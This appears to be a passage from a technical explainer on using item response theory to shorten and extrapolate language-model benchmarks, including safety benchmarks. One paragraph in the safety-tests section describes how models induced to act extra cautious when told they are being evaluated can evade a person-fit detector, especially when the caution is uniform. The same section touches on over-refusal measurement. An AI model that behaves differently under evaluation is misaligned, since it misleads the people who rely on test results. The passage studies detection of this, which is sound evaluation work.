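For example, suppose a model has answered several law questions, so its law ability has a variance of 0.25, while its maths ability still has a variance of 1. The questions to be predicted have a total weight of 10 on maths and 30 on law, so the total variance is 10 × 1 + 30 × 0.25 = 17.5. The next item can be pure maths or pure law, each with a = 1 and a one-half chance of success, and so a Fisher information of 0.25. The maths item would reduce the total variance by 2.0 and the law item by only 0.44, so the procedure asks the maths item next, even though law has more weight in the predictions. After each answer, the procedure updates the ability vector and C, then scores the remaining items again.

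### Sixteen answers and 112 tasks

The largest test of this approach uses WILD, a dataset Krumdick and colleagues built from 65 models' answers to 109,564 items. The items form 163 tasks from 27 datasets, including multiple-choice knowledge tests, mathematics, programming and finance. Every model answered every item under the same evaluation software. Krumdick and colleagues argue that a set of test questions is good if the answers to it predict performance on *other* tasks, and their experiments judge question sets by that standard.

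Their formula is MIRT with a general ability built in:

P(correct) = σ(α(θ_g + θ·K − δ))

The general ability θ_g affects every item, θ contains the model's other abilities, and δ is the item's difficulty. The training loss has a second term that predicts each answer from θ_g alone. This makes θ_g account for as much of the prediction as possible and keeps the estimates stable when there are few answers. Krumdick and colleagues used three dimensions in total because a factor analysis found three factors distinguishable from noise. The largest factor explained almost 70% of the variance.

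In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the item parameters to 55 models and then placed the other ten. In the main experiment, the new models answered questions from 16 tasks, and the aim was to predict those models' average scores on 112 other tasks. The mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points after 16 adaptively chosen questions and below 6 after 128.

An error of 7 points means a model with a true score of 60% might get a prediction of 53% or 67%. Some error is unavoidable, because Krumdick and colleagues computed each true score from 128 answers. Luck in those answers could produce an average error of up to about 3.5 points, even if the predicted chances were exactly right.

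But the 112 held-out tasks can come from the same datasets as the tasks used to place the model, because the 163 tasks come from only 27 datasets and the held-out ones were chosen at random. For example, a model's answers to precalculus questions from MATH could be used to predict its score on intermediate algebra from the same benchmark. Holding out whole datasets would be a stricter test.

The number of abilities worth estimating depends on how many answers are available. After 16 answers, the 2PL with adaptive questions was about as accurate overall as the multidimensional formula. The multidimensional formula did better on MATH and worse on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. After 128 answers, it had the lower error on every task. One general ability therefore accounts for most of what we can learn from 16 answers, and the other abilities help once there are enough answers to estimate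 them.

Krumdick and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, a separate linear regression for each task that predicts a model's score on that task from its marks on the questions it was asked. When all the questions were chosen in advance, this regression overtook the multidimensional formula at 1,024 answers. However, it needs a new fit for every task and every set of questions, whereas one ability vector can serve all the tasks.

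The number of answers can also be a misleading measure of cost. For GPT-4o, an average question from one puzzle task about faulty tables costs 60 times as much as a question about world religions from MMLU. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's score by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it was expected to use. This cut the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Simply choosing the cheapest items worked much worse, because many of them carry little information.

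### Short safety tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same idea to shorten their eight safety benchmarks. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the 2PL to three quarters of the models, chose the most informative items, and tested the short versions on the remaining quarter.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard using ten adaptively chosen items from each, or about 1% to 3% of the benchmark. The errors were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings. They also made three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of their factors. The test for refusal strictness had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items, but the test for contextual harm was barely better than random (0.065 compared with 0.067).

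The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks quickly as the number of items grows. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat it on five of the eight benchmarks, probably because adaptive selection looks for items that reveal the ability, whereas a benchmark's average also depends on many peculiarities of individual items. A random sample reflects those peculiarities in the right proportions. On a combined score for all eight benchmarks, adaptive selection stayed ahead up to about 100 items.

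Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also found that adaptive testing works on safety benchmarks, even though these benchmarks differ greatly in how well their items discriminate between models.

A short test is useful only if the model behaves during the test as it does elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined this by telling models in the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then calculated a *person-fit* statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is given its estimated ability. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones gets a poor value. With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal models, the statistic caught at least 90% of the cases where models were extra cautious only on certain items. It caught only 35% of the cases where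 they were extra cautious throughout, because uniform caution looks like a different but normal ability. Comparing the model's new ability estimate with an earlier one caught 84% of these uniformly cautious cases.

### A model stronger than the pool

In all these experiments except the one with six newer models, the researchers chose the test models at random, so the pool usually contained models at least as strong as the one being tested. No model in the EmbedLLM dataset came out after April 2024, and none of BenchMIRT's came out after March 2025, so both pools are much weaker than the models people now most want to evaluate. There are several reasons to expect that placing a new leading model will be less reliable.

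The prior pulls unusual models towards the average of the pool. If a model passes 16 items with a = 1 and b = 0, a standard normal prior gives it an ability of about 1.97, whether its true ability is 3 or 6. Harder items would help only if the pool provides good estimates of their difficulty. If every model in the pool fails an item, the answers show only that it is too hard for them. Krumdick and colleagues leave such items out of the fit and predict that every new model will also fail them. This is sensible for a model of ordinary strength, but a much stronger model might pass many of them.

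Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested the hard case, where the new models are stronger than those used for fitting. On each of seven datasets, they ranked models by their true scores, fitted the prediction methods to 30 models from the bottom 50% or 70%, and estimated the scores of the top 30% from those models' answers to 10% of the questions.

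The simplest baseline is the model's average on a random sample of questions, which uses nothing from the pool. It beat every method but one on all four measures, two of error and two of ranking. The methods rely on patterns among the weaker models, and those patterns no longer held. The method gp-IRT, which mixes an IRT prediction with the model's average on the sampled questions, declined less than the others.

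The exception was AIPW (augmented inverse probability weighting), which uses the sampled answers to correct the predictions. Suppose a fitted formula predicts that a model will pass 60% of a benchmark and 62% of the sampled questions, but the model passes 80% of the sample. With a random sample, AIPW adds the 18-point difference to the 60% prediction and estimates the full score at 78%. This largely cancels the formula's error if the error is similar on the questions that weren't asked. Even so, AIPW's confidence intervals overlapped those of the plain average.

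For a model beyond the range of the pool, it is therefore safer to ask a random sample of questions and trust the answers over the formula when they disagree. But a sample from one benchmark is little help in predicting the score on another, so this correction isn't available when predicting results on a benchmark that the new model hasn't taken, as in WILD.

### Vectors from the text of the answers

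A mark of 0 hides which wrong answer a model gave. Two models that choose the same wrong option may have something in common that two models with different wrong options don't, but a correctness matrix treats both pairs alike. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, use this extra information in a method called the Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS):

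1. Give the new model a few questions that the earlier models have already answered.
2. Turn each answer into a vector. For free text, they use an embedding model. For multiple-choice questions, the vector only records which option the model chose.
3. Compute the distance between every pair of models from the differences between their answers.
4. Place the models in a space of eight dimensions so that the distances there match these as closely as possible.
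5. Fit a linear regression from the earlier models' positions to their full benchmark scores, and apply it to the new model.

The new model's answers don't need marking. Helm and colleagues tested the method on four tasks from HELM with up to 95 models, and always left the new model's relatives out of the pool. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points with 16 questions. The Rasch model is the version of IRT they used for comparison.

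| Method | Legal questions | Medical questions | Translation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the pool | 9.3 | 13.1 | 4.9 | 23.4 |
| Model's average on the 16 questions | 9.6 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Rasch model | 8.0 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 6.5 |
| DKPS | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| DKPS and Rasch combined | 5.0 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

DKPS did best on legal questions and translation. The Rasch model's poor result on translation may be due to the scoring, which gives partial credit instead of marking answers right or wrong. Marks were more useful than text on mathematics, where DKPS had an error of 7.0 points with 64 questions, compared with 3.9 for the plain average.

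DKPS requires all the models to have answered the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by comparing answers to *similar* questions, giving more weight to closer matches. One model's solution to a quadratic equation can then be compared with another model's solution to a different one. With one question from each of 18 tasks, and different questions for each model, the method's average error was 13.7 points. Using the models' own marks on those questions gave an error of 29.2 points, but a single mark is a very weak baseline because, on tasks marked right or wrong, it estimates every score as either 0% or 100%. With eight questions per task, the marks had a lower error than the method (9.2 points compared with 10.9), and combining the two reduced the error to 7.3.

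These methods don't solve the problem of predicting scores for models stronger than those in the pool. The second averages the scores of the five most similar models in the pool, so its prediction can't exceed the pool's best score. A linear regression can predict a higher score, but only by assuming that the pattern among weaker models also holds for stronger ones.

### When nearly every answer is correct

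A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models pass almost all of it. An item with a = 1 that a model has a 0.99 chance of passing has an information of only 0.0099, so about 25 such items provide as much information as one that the model has an even chance of passing. Recording which options models choose on multiple-choice questions doesn't help either, because models that answer correctly choose the same option. But two models can reach the same correct answer in very different ways, and transcripts of their reasoning, messages and tool use may show which is more capable.

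*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this by recreating saturation with past models. For each half-year, the researchers used models from the previous half-year as references and called an item saturated if the three best references passed it. They then tried to estimate new models' abilities using only transcripts of saturated items that those models had solved. They took the true abilities from an IRT fit to the harder items, which they withheld from the estimation methods.

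The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model decides whether a new model's transcript or a reference model's shows more ability. Across 16 models and four subjects, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. Scoring each transcript by itself, or using measures such as its length, did not reliably beat the baseline.

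The 5.3-fold improvement is partly due to a weak baseline, which assumes that models don't improve from one half-year to the next. If new models were on average one unit better than the references, this alone would add 1 to the baseline's squared error. A baseline that continued the recent trend would be harder to beat. Pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity, where the transcripts include tool use, and not in science or mathematics considered separately.

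Judging's errors didn't grow when the new models were stronger than every reference model, which is the case where the other methods have the most difficulty. Many companies don't publish their models' full reasoning, and hiding it roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. With reasoning hidden for all models, judging still beat the baseline in coding on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

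Pairwise judging failed on models that reason at length before answering. Developers released the first such models in the study in early 2025, and the reference models were all older ones that don't reason this way. The method underestimated the mathematical ability of the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its average squared error on them was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts lowered the error only to 3.37, so the length of the reasoning wasn't the only cause.
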